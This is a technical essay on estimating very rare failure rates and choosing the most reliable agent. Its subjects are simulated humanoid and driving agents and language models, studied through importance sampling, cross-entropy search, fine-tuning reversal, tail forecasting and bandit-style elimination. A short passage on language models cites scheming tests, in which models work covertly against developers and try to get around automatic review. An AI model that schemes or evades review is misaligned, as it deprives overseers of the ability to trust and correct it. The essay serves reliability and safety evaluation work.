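With α = 1, the tester sees a hundred times as many failures as with direct sampling, but the estimate is no more precise. This is because the tester now hardly ever runs the easy poses. A fall from an easy pose is therefore extremely rare, but it has 10,000 times the weight of a fall from a hard pose, so a single one would ruin the estimate. At α = 1/2, the weights differ by a factor of only 100, and the tester needs about 1/26 as many runs as with direct sampling for the same variance.

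The symmetry in the last column is general. Each run's contribution to the estimate has the same average whatever α is, so its variance depends only on the average of its square. When *f* is exact, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)^\alpha]\;\mathbb{E}[f(X)^{1-\alpha}],$$

which doesn't change if we swap α and 1 − α. At α = 0 and α = 1 it equals *p*, the value for direct sampling. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (the square of an average product is at most the product of the average squares) gives

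$$\left(\mathbb{E}[f(X)^{1/2}]\right)^2 = \left(\mathbb{E}[f(X)^{\alpha/2} f(X)^{(1-\alpha)/2}]\right)^2 \le \mathbb{E}[f(X)^\alpha]\;\mathbb{E}[f(X)^{1-\alpha}].$$

The left side is the value at α = 1/2, so no other power can do better. Uesato and colleagues prove the stronger result that no other proposal distribution of any form does better.

Textbooks on rare events usually recommend testing starting situations in proportion to their risk of failure, *f*\*, rather than its square root. The two recommendations agree when the starting situation completely determines the outcome, because *f*\* is then always 0 or 1 and equals its square root. They differ here because the humanoid sometimes falls and sometimes stays up from the same pose, depending on random influences (*Z*) that the tester can't see.

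We can use the same formula to work out when a predictor is worth having. If every pose is equally risky, *f*\* is constant and even a perfect predictor saves no runs. If all failures come from a fraction *s* of the poses, and those poses are equally risky, a perfect predictor reduces the number of runs by a factor of 1/*s*. In the example, failures from the easy poses make up only 1% of the total, yet they reduce the saving from 100-fold to 26-fold, because the tester has to use half the runs to check for them.

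A real predictor is never exact, so Uesato and colleagues leave α adjustable. They suggest that a larger α may work better if *f* overestimates the risk, and a smaller α if *f* underestimates it. A constant factor in *f* cancels, so this advice can apply only to errors that vary from pose to pose. A simpler reason to lower α is distrust of the predictor, since a lower α moves the procedure back towards direct sampling.

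### What the predictor gained

| | Direct sampling | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to estimate one humanoid agent's failure rate to within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| The same for a driving agent | 11,000 | 750 |
| Failure rate of the humanoid agent picked (median of five repetitions) | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Over a million runs in deployment, the agent picked with the predictor would fall about 10 times, compared with 33 for the agent picked by direct sampling. The predictor quickly ruled out the worst checkpoints, while with direct sampling many of the fifty were still candidates at the end.

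This is largely because the predictor cut the number of runs needed to estimate the humanoid agent's failure rate by a factor of 34. If the reduction was similar for the other checkpoints, 10,000 guided runs per agent gave as much information as about 340,000 direct ones, slightly more than the 333,000 needed to rank two agents that fail once and three times in 110,000 runs. The guided runs were therefore just enough to distinguish agents whose failure rates differed threefold, and the experiment found a threefold improvement. Getting as much information by direct sampling would have taken about 17 million runs for all fifty agents, or 490 CPU-days at the reported speed.

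The 34-fold saving also suggests that the humanoid's failures are about as concentrated as if they all came from 3% of the starting poses. The 15-fold saving for the driving agents corresponds to about 7% of the tracks. The true concentration is probably higher in both cases, because an imperfect predictor captures only part of the possible saving.

A factor of three is a generous definition of accuracy, but the predictor was also well ahead when Uesato and colleagues repeated the comparison with factors of two and five. This makes it less likely that the threshold was chosen to favor the method.

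Each of the five repetitions with the predictor produced a more robust agent than any of the five with direct sampling. If the two methods were equally good and the ten results independent, this would happen by chance once in 252 experiments, so the result is unlikely to be due to luck in the test runs. However, all ten repetitions used the same fifty checkpoints, so they can't show that the result would hold for another set of agents.

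### How reliable the reference values are

All these comparisons need a reference value for each agent's true failure rate. Uesato and colleagues estimated it by direct sampling, running each agent 160,000 times, or 8 million runs in all. This was sixteen times the budget of the selection experiment, but still too few runs to measure the best agents well.

Two of the fifty agents never failed in 160,000 runs. Uesato and colleagues gave each of them a failure rate of 1/160,000 instead of zero and called this conservative. It is conservative compared with zero, but the true rates could be higher. An agent that fails on average once in 110,000 runs has a 23% chance of completing 160,000 without a failure. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 1/53,000, three times the assigned value, though the true rates could also be far lower. An agent that failed exactly once also has a reference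 value of 1/160,000, so the reference values don't distinguish it from an agent that never failed.

The estimates for the other good agents have a similar problem. The last checkpoint's rate of one in 50,000 corresponds to about three failures in 160,000 runs. For a count of three, the 95% interval is 0.6 to 8.8 expected failures, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 260,000. A rate of one in 100,000 corresponds to one or two failures. The claim that the predictor's pick was twice as reliable as the last checkpoint therefore depends on a difference of one or two failures, and the claim that the last checkpoint beat direct sampling's pick is also uncertain.

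The figure of 1 in 30,000 for direct sampling is probably much more precise, because it is an average over many tied agents. If thirty agents were tied, for example, it would be based on about 160 failures.

The strength of the predictor's result depends on which agents it picked, and especially on how many different ones. If all five repetitions picked the same agent, the result depends on that agent's reference value, and the repetitions don't make that value more accurate. An ordinary agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000 has a 10% chance of failing no more than twice in 160,000 runs, which would make it look like one of the best. This kind of luck is much less likely to explain the gap if the repetitions picked several different agents.

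Noise in the reference values can also hide a gain. Uesato and colleagues point out that a perfect selection method might pick the agent with the lowest true failure rate and get no credit, because another agent had fewer failures in the reference runs.

### Taking the last checkpoint

The reference values rise and fall during training, and later checkpoints are often less robust than earlier ones. In most reinforcement learning, by contrast, the average reward increases fairly steadily, so people simply take the last checkpoint. Uesato and colleagues' explanation is that an agent seldom fails late in training, so training provides very little information about failures and does little to reduce them. The agent can keep getting better at its ordinary task while its failure rate drifts up or down.

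Some of the rise and fall must be noise. If all fifty agents had a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 50,000, we would expect two to have no failures in 160,000 runs and five to have six or more. A chart of their robustness would look very jagged, ranging from below 27,000 to 160,000.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, offer some support for the idea that reliability can get worse during training. They trained a walking humanoid twice with different settings, and both times its performance dropped after the first phase. The last checkpoint may be a good agent, but being last is weak evidence that it rarely fails, so the team should test it along with the others. Uesato and colleagues considered the final agent a poor choice, so for their own experiments on finding failures in humanoids they used the version their predictor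 had selected.

### Whether failures carry over from weaker agents

The selection experiment covered one task and one training process. The driving agents were used only in the experiments on finding failures and estimating their rate. The conditions of the selection experiment also favoured the predictor, because its data came from the same training process as the fifty checkpoints and covered most of the period in which they were saved. A team choosing between agents from different training processes or companies would have no single log covering them all. It could train a separate predictor for each agent, but if one predictor were much better than another, the estimated failure rates would differ in precision even with equal budgets, making the comparison less fair.

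The method depends on the strong agents failing in roughly the same situations as the weak ones. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested this more directly by taking training logs for three tasks and rerunning most of the recorded starting situations with the final agent. For a humanoid, 439 situations that had ended in failure during training now ended in success, and 406 went the other way. The reported failure rates imply that about 40% of the recorded failures failed again, compared with about 4% of the recorded successes. So although most of the recorded failures disappeared, a situation that had ended in failure was still roughly ten times as likely to fail as one that had ended in success.

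The corresponding figures are about 60% and 6% for a self-driving car, and 40% and less than 0.5% for a parking task. Xu and colleagues ran each situation only once, so some of the changes are due to chance rather than improvement in the agent, and the true connection is probably stronger than these figures suggest. But these agents fail in 1% to 13% of runs. The overlap with weak agents' failures may be smaller for an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs, because its few remaining failures might be unusual.

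Biagiola and Tonella rebuilt the guided search of Uesato and colleagues as a baseline for their own method. They gave each method 100 tests. In the two tasks with random outcomes, they counted a situation as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of ten runs. In the parking task, guided search found 13 failures on average and random testing found 1. In the driving task, the averages were 5 and 1. In the humanoid task, both averages round to 1, although Biagiola and Tonella report a statistically significant advantage for guided search in all three tasks.

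This is far from the 3,100-fold speed-up in the original humanoid experiment, and the smaller amount of data is probably a large part of the reason. Biagiola and Tonella's humanoid log contained about 7,000 episodes, with 270 failures left after they removed the earliest part, whereas the original predictor learned from 200,000 episodes. Their humanoid predictor was also the most accurate of their three on held-out data from the training log, with 62% of its predicted failures correct, against 24% and 25% for the other two. It still helped the least in finding failures in the finished agent, so a predictor that performs well on the log may not perform well on the agent the team wants to test.

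Xu and colleagues got better results from guided search in what are nominally the same three tasks. With 50 tests and a simple neural network as the predictor, the search found 11.6 new failures for the humanoid, compared with 4 for the best method without a predictor. These agents leave less room for improvement. One that fails in 6.6% of random tests can fail at most about fifteen times as often under any search, so a thousandfold speed-up is impossible.

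Both teams also improved the predictor. When Biagiola and Tonella had too few failures to learn from, they trained it on near misses instead, measured for example by how close the robot's body came to the height that counted as a fall. With agents trained in a simpler setting, this raised the average number of humanoid failures in 100 tests from 3 to 12. Xu and colleagues trained a model to simulate, step by step, the episode that would follow from a starting situation, and to predict failure from the simulation. Ten such models together found 21.5 new humanoid failures in 50 tests, compared with 14.3 for ten simple networks. Near misses look especially promising for choosing a reliable agent, since they remain common long after failures become rare.

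A later method made smaller gains. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduced it in 2026 and tested agents, including a humanoid, that had failed fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. The method reduced the number of tests needed to find a first failure by at least 40%, but that reduction wouldn't be enough to tell apart agents that fail once in 100,000 runs.

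All of this work is about finding failures. Neither Biagiola and Tonella nor Xu and colleagues estimate failure rates from their guided tests or use them to choose between agents. Their results therefore support the predictor but do not confirm the threefold gain in selection.

Researchers have studied the estimation half separately. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses importance sampling to evaluate a controller for the Go2, a four-legged robot, which fails about once in 2,800 runs. The case for importance sampling is stronger with a real robot than in simulation, because 50 physical trials under direct sampling would probably contain no failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) provides an upper bound on the failure rate, which the 2018 method lacks. The bound holds with a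 stated probability after a finite number of guided tests, so a team could check an agent against an absolute limit as well as rank it. The bound requires a maximum on the weights, and a higher maximum makes it looser.

Large weights are the main practical danger in the method. They arise when the predictor assigns a low risk to situations where the agent fails. The tester then rarely runs those situations, and a single failure in one of them dominates the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how this can make an estimate collapse even when the guided tests produce many failures. A common precaution is to draw some of the tests from the original distribution. If a tenth of the tests come from it, no failure can have a weight above ten. The Go2 evaluation uses such a mixture, as does *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies importance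 sampling to language models.

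## Separating language models that rarely fail

Tests of language models often end with no failures too. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives some examples. Researchers trained OpenAI's o4-mini not to scheme, or work covertly against its developers, and then found no misgrading in 2,800 runs. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra gives a 0.0% share of samples and no attempts to get around automatic review.

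If a language model completes 2,800 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.11% by the rule of three, or one failure in 930 runs. Two models with this result could still have very different failure rates, and the test can't rank them.

Whether a language model fails also depends on chance in both the prompt it receives and the answer it samples. It samples each answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a failure on the next. The failure rate in use averages over both sources of chance. Some methods below vary the prompt and others study repeated answers to a single prompt, and this difference affects whether their estimates can rank two models.

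### Shifting the tests towards failures

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a team at Carnegie Mellon University compared three small models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b set to low reasoning effort, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The team built nine templates from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, by replacing names and numbers with parameters. Template 0, for example, describes a fish with smaller fish attached to it, and the answer is their combined length as a percentage of the larger fish's length. Each template produces about 100,000 questions, and a formula gives the correct answer to each.

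In each run, the model answers one question several times, and the most common answer is used as its final answer. The run fails if that answer is wrong or there is a tie. Voting over more answers makes a model more reliable, so the same model with four votes and with sixteen should count as two different agents. On Template 0, Qwen's failure rate falls from 0.150% with four votes to 0.061% with sixteen.

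The failures are concentrated in a few questions. In one template, the task is to find how many of a juggler's balls are blue, and 82% of gpt-oss's failures on it involve the fraction 2/7, one of 31 possible values. In one example, the model calculates 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

The team used the cross-entropy method to find such values automatically:

1. Give every value of every parameter the same probability.
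2. Draw a batch of questions and run the model on them.
3. For each value of each parameter, calculate its share of the failures.
4. Move each value's probability a tenth of the way towards that share.
5. After ten rounds, estimate the failure rate by importance sampling, with 10% to 50% of the questions drawn from the original distribution.

Step 3 has to correct for the fact that later batches contain more of the suspicious questions. Each failure therefore gets a weight *w*, its question's original probability divided by its current one. The share for value *j* of parameter *i* is

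$$\frac{\sum_{\text{failures}} w\,\mathbf{1}[z_i = j]}{\sum_{\text{failures}} w},$$

where the indicator is 1 if the question used that value and 0 otherwise. If 2/7 accounts for 82% of failures in every round, its probability rises from 3% to 11% after one round and to about 55% after ten.

The method adjusts each parameter separately, so it can waste tests when failures depend on combinations of parameters. If a model fails on 35 × 43 and on 20 × 17, the method will also test 35 × 17 and 20 × 43 more often.

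It also aims to test questions in proportion to their risk, whereas the best proposal for the humanoid agents used the square root of the risk. Voting reduces this difference, because with many votes most questions either almost always fail or almost never do. This may partly explain why the savings grow with the number of votes. The team's own explanation is that voting filters out random errors and leaves the systematic ones, which are more concentrated.

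The method's main weakness for choosing between very reliable models is in step 3. If a batch contains no failures, the algorithm has no shares to calculate and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 questions and the tester draws 1,000 questions per round. There is a 90% chance that all ten rounds find no failures. The tester will then have done 10,000 runs of direct sampling without learning where failures are more likely.

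Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by learning from weaker checkpoints. A tester could try something similar here by using fewer votes. On Template 8, Qwen failed about once in 5,100 questions with four votes, but never with eight or sixteen. The four-vote failures might show which questions to test with sixteen votes, if the same kinds of questions are hardest for both versions.

### What the estimates can rank

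The table gives the estimated failure rates with sixteen votes, each based on a million draws.

| Template | gpt-oss | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0254% | 0.0328% | 0.0614% |
| 1 | no failures | no failures | 0.0216% |
| 2 | 2.55% | 0.335% | 7.21% |
| 3 | no failures | no failures | 0.929% |
| 4 | 0.371% | 2.59% | 4.47% |
| 5 | no failures | no failures | 0.0203% |
| 6 | no failures | 0.0953% | 0.308% |
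| 7 | 0.0517% | no failures | 0.114% |
| 8 | 0.161% | no failures | no failures |

On Template 0, all three models are more than 99.9% accurate, so a test of a few hundred questions would usually show them as equal. The 99% intervals around the three estimates don't overlap, which supports the order gpt-oss, Gemini, Qwen.

Direct sampling with a million runs per model would also have found this order. The Poisson calculation used for the humanoid agents gives about 300,000 direct runs per model to rank gpt-oss and Gemini correctly 95% of the time, and about 20,000 to rank gpt-oss and Qwen. The reported savings on this template, about fourfold for gpt-oss and fivefold for Gemini, would reduce the 300,000 runs to about 70,000. At sixteen answers per run, each model would still have to produce more than a million answers.

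The ranking also depends on the template. Gpt-oss is more reliable than Gemini on Template 4 but less reliable on Template 2. If users asked all nine kinds of question equally often, the average failure rates would be 0.35% for gpt-oss, 0.34% for Gemini and 1.46% for Qwen. More than 90% of gpt-oss's and Gemini's failures would come from Templates 2 and 4, where direct sampling would measure the rates easily. Precise estimates of the rarest failures therefore hardly affect the choice in this case, but they matter if the model will be used only for tasks on which every candidate is very reliable.

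Ten of the 27 combinations of model and template had no failures. All ten have the same interval, from 0 to 0.00053%, so the results can't show whether gpt-oss or Gemini is better on Templates 1, 3 and 5.

That interval is probably too narrow. Its upper limit is correct for a million independent runs, but the Carnegie Mellon team saved computing time by drawing its votes from a store of 16 answers per question from Qwen, 32 from Gemini and 40 from gpt-oss. These answers are enough for only 100,000 to 250,000 separate votes of sixteen on each template, which would raise the limit to between about 0.002% and 0.005%.

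Reusing answers may also make Qwen look worse than it is. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote of 16 fresh answers fails 0.7% of the time. If the 16 answers are instead drawn with replacement from a store, the vote fails about 4% of the time on average when the store holds 16 answers, and 2% when it holds 40. The size of the effect on the results depends on how many questions the models answer this inconsistently.

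The savings over direct sampling ranged from none to 156-fold. The largest was for Gemini on Template 6 with sixteen votes, where 81% of its failures involved a single number. There was almost no saving with four votes on the same template, and hardly any on Template 4, where Gemini's failures are common and spread out. These figures come from the best of the many combinations of batch size and test size that the team tried. A tester with a new model wouldn't know the best combination in advance and should expect to save less.

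### Measuring the failure where it is common

Reichherzer and colleagues work around the shortage of failures by changing the model. They study fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular purpose. In their main example, Qwen3-8B is fine-tuned to write code that compares two secret tokens (strings like passwords) in constant time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because an attacker can learn about the secret from how long the test takes. Two thousand runs of either the original or the fine-tuned model typically produce no failures, so direct sampling on this scale can't show whether the fine-tuning helped.

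Their method reverses the effect of the fine-tuning and then goes further in the same direction. Suppose the original model is choosing its next token, and the odds of starting an insecure comparison are 1 to 1,000. Fine-tuning reduces them to 1 to 10,000. One step in the opposite direction from the original model gives odds of 1 to 100, and two steps give 1 to 10. In general, if *M* is the original model and *N* the fine-tuned one, the altered model's probability for the next token *u* is

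$$p_\alpha(u) \propto p_M(u)\left(\frac{p_M(u)}{p_N(u)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, α = 0 gives the original, and larger values make the suppressed failure more common. At α = 4.5, the altered model failed 124 times in 1,024 runs.

The next task is to work back from this measurement to the two real models. Reichherzer and colleagues observe that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a nearly straight line over part of the range of α. They can find the line's slope from the same 124 failures. The failure rate *P*(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers *y*, so

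$$\frac{d \log P}{d\alpha} = \sum_{\text{failing } y} \frac{p_\alpha(y)}{P(\alpha)}\,\frac{d \log p_\alpha(y)}{d\alpha}.$$

The right side is an average over failing answers of how quickly each becomes more likely as α rises. The token probabilities give this rate for every answer sampled. If the average is *s*, the estimated failure rate at another setting β is

$$\hat{P}(\beta) = \hat{P}(\alpha)\, e^{-(\alpha-\beta)s}.$$

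The choice of α matters because the line bends as failures approach 100%. One step past the chosen setting, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the reference values. To choose the setting, Reichherzer and colleagues first run a scan that measures how far the altered model's answers have moved from the original's. This scan doesn't require labeling answers as failures or successes. They then label about 1,000 runs at one setting.

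Importance sampling gives a second estimate by reweighting the same failures. The method doesn't require a straight line, but the altered model has to produce the kinds of failure the real model does.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method on 41 failure rates, covering short pieces of code and complete functions. The straight-line estimate was within a factor of three of the reference value in 37 cases. Running each model directly about 1,000 times produced no failures for 30 of 49 targets in the short-code tests. The 41 cases include only those with at least five failures in the reference runs, so the results are weaker evidence about even rarer failures.

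### When a factor of three is accurate enough

If the two models come from the same pair, the comparison can be more accurate than either model's estimated failure rate. Both estimates start from the same measured failure rate, so errors in that measurement cancel. The estimated ratio between the fine-tuned and original models is *e*^(−*s*). The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away from α = 4.5, so an error of 0.1 in the slope *s* makes its estimated failure rate wrong by a factor of 1.7, but makes the ratio wrong by only about 10%. This assumes that the line stays straight.

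However, the straight-line estimate can show only how much fine-tuning helped, not whether it helped. Reichherzer and colleagues' algorithm gives an estimate only when the slope is positive, and a positive slope always puts the fine-tuned model ahead. The importance-sampling estimate could put either model ahead, so a team choosing between the two versions should check it as well. In the token example, a few hundred thousand direct runs confirmed that the fine-tuned model failed less often.

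Two unrelated models are harder to compare because each needs its own pair of checkpoints and its own altered model, so the errors no longer cancel. If both estimates are correct to within a factor of three, their ratio can still be wrong by a factor of nine. The error is usually smaller, as Reichherzer and colleagues report that the ratio of estimate to reference typically varies by a factor of 1.78 for short code and 2.36 for complete functions. If these errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the chance of ranking two models correctly is as follows.

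| True ratio of failure rates | Short code | Complete functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 69% | 63% |
| 2 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 91% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 97% |

The real chances may be somewhat higher, because noise in the reference values causes part of the variation. If the models' failure rates differ threefold, 1,000 labelled runs per model would rank them reasonably well, whereas direct sampling can need hundreds of thousands when failures are very rare. If the rates differ by less than a factor of two, the method is only moderately better than guessing.

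One pair of results shows how the ranking can go wrong. The task was to load a data file without running malicious code hidden in it. For two checkpoints one training step apart, the estimates were about 9 and 1 failures per 100,000 runs, which suggested a ninefold improvement. Direct sampling found 5 failures in 50,000 runs of the earlier checkpoint and 8 in 100,000 runs of the later one, which is no evidence of a real difference.

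The kind of failure had changed. Fine-tuning had taught the model to use a safe loading function, and reversing the fine-tuning brought back the unsafe one. But in the direct runs, all the code that failed the test used the safe function and failed because it didn't handle one type of error. The same problem can affect failure predictors trained on weaker agents, and it affects importance sampling too. On another task, where none of the reference failures appeared among the altered model's failures, the importance-sampling estimate was about 80 times too low.

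### Rates for one prompt

Several other teams use importance sampling to estimate how often a model fails on one fixed prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make harmful answers more common by adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activations as it writes, a method called steering. They then reweight the answers to estimate the original model's rate. Their estimates match those from direct sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

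Models that tie on one answer per request can differ when more answers are sampled. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they answered each request once, choosing the most likely token at each step. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. This comparison used direct sampling, so it doesn't show that the importance-sampling estimates rank models correctly.

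It also measures the share of requests that a model answers harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples, rather than the failure rate. A request with one harmful answer therefore counts as much as a request where every answer is harmful. A model that fails once in 5,000 answers on three quarters of requests would look worse than one that always fails on a tenth of them, although the second fails more than 600 times as often.

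A model's failure rate on one prompt may be a poor guide to its reliability in general, since small changes in wording can change the rate enormously. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, but a 28% chance for a paraphrase with much the same meaning. They checked their estimates by directly sampling 10,000 answers per request, which is too few to confirm a rate as low as 1 in 8 million.

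Steering can find the right direction only from examples of the failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* removes this requirement by training a copy of the model towards the failure, guided by a score that rises as the failure gets closer. On GPT-2 Small, the method estimated probabilities below 1 in 10 million from 128 samples after training. The 95th-percentile error averaged about a factor of 16. This is impressive for such rare events, but two models' failure rates would have to differ greatly for such estimates to rank them reliably.

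*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. It pauses the model partway through its answers, groups the unfinished answers by the model's internal activations, then copies answers in small groups and drops some from crowded ones. Adjusting the weight given to each answer keeps the estimate correct on average, however the groups are chosen. A tester can also reuse the samples if the definition of failure changes, which would help with disputes such as whether cheating counts as failure.

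*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) searches for rare behaviour by repeatedly rewriting an answer from a random point onward and tending to keep versions closer to that behaviour. It demonstrates the method on a very small model that writes children's stories, looking for unusually hard-to-read ones. Iterative Unalignment tried the method on events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000 and found none.

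### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk across many prompts. They first find the probability *p* that each prompt in a test set produces the failure. A prompt that the model handles safely on one run can still have a *p* above zero, so the tester has something to work with before seeing any failures. They then convert each probability to a score,

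$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and look at the ten prompts with the highest scores. Among such high-risk prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. Extending the line from 1,000 test prompts gives a forecast for the riskiest prompt in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecast of the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Because the forecast depends on only ten prompts, a different test set can change it considerably.

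The highest failure probability on any single prompt is a poor basis for choosing a model by failure rate. Suppose model H fails 90% of the time on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the others, while model J fails once in 10,000 runs on every prompt. H has a far higher maximum, but it fails only 9 times per million runs, compared with 100 for J. The chance of at least one failure across *n* prompts, which Jones and colleagues also forecast, is the better measure because it rises with the average failure rate.

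They tested their forecasts on several Claude models but didn't use them to rank those models by reliability. They did use the forecasts to choose which of two models should write prompts designed to cause failures. The forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 54% of the time. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. This suggests the forecasts would separate only models with very different failure rates.

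The table compares what each method needs and what its developers used it for.

| Source | What varies | Access needed | Comparison of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* | Questions and answers | Answers only | Three unrelated models |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Token probabilities from two related checkpoints | Checkpoints of one model |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Model weights | Five models, but by direct sampling |
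| *Iterative Unalignment* | Answers to one prompt | Model weights | Accuracy of single estimates |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Internal activations | Accuracy of single estimates |
| Dorman and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Ability to restart an answer partway | One small model |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts and answers | Token probabilities or many repeated answers | Prompt writers only |

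A team that can use the candidates only through a website or API will usually have to use the cross-entropy method or repeated sampling. With access to the weights, the team could estimate the failure rate on each of many prompts and average the results, but it would still need as many prompts. If all of a model's failures come from one prompt in 1,000, a random set of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of including no prompt that causes failures, however accurately the team measures the rate on each.

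## Dividing the runs among the candidates

Guided tests yield more information per run, but the team still has to decide how many runs to give each candidate. Uesato and colleagues gave all fifty humanoid agents the same amount of computing, although their predictor quickly ruled out the worst checkpoints. A team could instead drop weak candidates early and give the remaining runs to the others.

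The best way to divide the runs depends on what the team has fixed in advance. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) describes two settings. With a fixed budget, the team has a set number of runs and wants the smallest chance of a wrong choice. With fixed confidence, the team sets the largest chance of error it will accept, such as 5%, and tests until it can meet that limit, using as few runs as possible on average. *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) states that fixed-budget procedures usually need fewer runs for the same accuracy, but can't guarantee that accuracy.

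### Dropping half the candidates at a time

Sequential halving is a simple procedure for a fixed budget:

1. Divide the budget equally into stages. The number of stages is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, rounded up.
2. In each stage, run every remaining candidate equally often.
3. Drop the half that failed most often, breaking ties at random.
4. Choose the last candidate left.

With fifty candidates and 500,000 runs, there are six stages of about 83,000 runs.

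| Stage | Candidates | Runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 25 | 3,333 |
| 3 | 13 | 6,410 |
| 4 | 7 | 11,905 |
| 5 | 4 | 20,833 |
| 6 | 2 | 41,667 |

The last two candidates get about 86,000 runs each, compared with 10,000 under equal division.

The invented set has ten weak agents (one failure in 1,000 runs), twenty middling ones (one in 30,000) and twenty strong ones (one in 110,000). In the first stage, about eight weak agents fail, along with one or two of the others. Halving has to drop 25 agents, so it also drops about 15 at random from the forty or so that haven't failed. Many of those 15 are strong, but this doesn't matter much because the set has enough strong agents. By a rough calculation, halving ends with a strong agent about 83% of the time, and its pick has an expected failure rate of about 1 in 76,000. Equal division picks a strong agent 56% of the time, and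 its pick has an expected failure rate of about 1 in 50,000. It would need about 3.3 million runs to match halving.

Much of this gain comes from giving more runs to fewer agents. If the team tested only ten of the fifty, chosen at random, with 50,000 runs each, it would pick a strong agent about 77% of the time.

Halving works only when good agents are common. If one agent fails once in 110,000 runs and the other 49 fail three times as often, the first stage chooses almost at random and drops the best agent nearly half the time. A failure predictor would help. If each guided run were as informative as 34 direct runs, as in the humanoid estimation experiment, the first stage would be equivalent to about 57,000 direct runs per agent, enough for about 85% of the middling agents in the invented set to fail at least once.

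*On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) describes a version of successive rejects that drops one candidate at a time and breaks ties arbitrarily. If a program breaks ties by position in a list ordered by training time, it will always favour earlier checkpoints or always favour later ones when candidates tie.

Successive rejects ranks candidates on all their runs so far, while the version of sequential halving in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) uses only the runs from the current stage. When failures are rare, it makes sense to count those from every stage.

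*Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023) reports that procedures that drop candidates in phases do better in numerical tests than those that choose each run using confidence bounds. But elimination isn't always better than equal division. Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023) show in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* that equal division beats successive rejects on some problems. They also prove that for two candidates scored as success or failure, no fixed-budget algorithm can match equal division on every problem and beat it on at least one. Their results concern how fast the chance of error falls as the budget grows.

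### Stopping after a set number of failures

With two candidates, the team can still save runs by stopping early. Suppose one agent fails once in 110,000 runs and the other fails three times as often. The team alternates between them and drops the first to fail. The first failure is three times as likely to come from the worse agent, so the team keeps the better one 75% of the time. On average this takes 27,500 runs of each agent.

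One failure is weak evidence, so the team might instead drop the first agent to reach five failures. This keeps the better agent if the worse one gets to five while the better one has failed at most four times:

$$P = \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5 \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{4+k}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^k \approx 0.951.$$

The test ends after 6.5 failures on average, or about 180,000 runs of each agent.

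| Rule | Better agent kept | Average runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the first to fail | 75% | 27,500 |
| Drop the first to reach three failures | 90% | 104,000 |
| Drop the first to reach five failures | 95% | 180,000 |
| Drop the first to fall three failures behind | 96% | 153,000 |
| Run both a fixed number of times, tossing a coin for ties | 95% | 290,000 |

Stopping when one agent reaches five failures takes 38% fewer runs than a fixed-length test with the same accuracy. Stopping when one agent has three more failures than the other takes even fewer. This second rule is a case of the sequential probability ratio test. As Snyder, Hancock and colleagues note in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), that test needs the fewest runs on average for given error rates when choosing between two exact hypotheses. Here, the hypotheses are the two ways of assigning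 the known failure rates to the agents. The five-failure rule always stops by the ninth failure, whereas two similar agents can go on for a long time without either getting three ahead.

None of these rules limits the number of runs. Two agents that never fail would keep the test going forever, so the team should also set a maximum.

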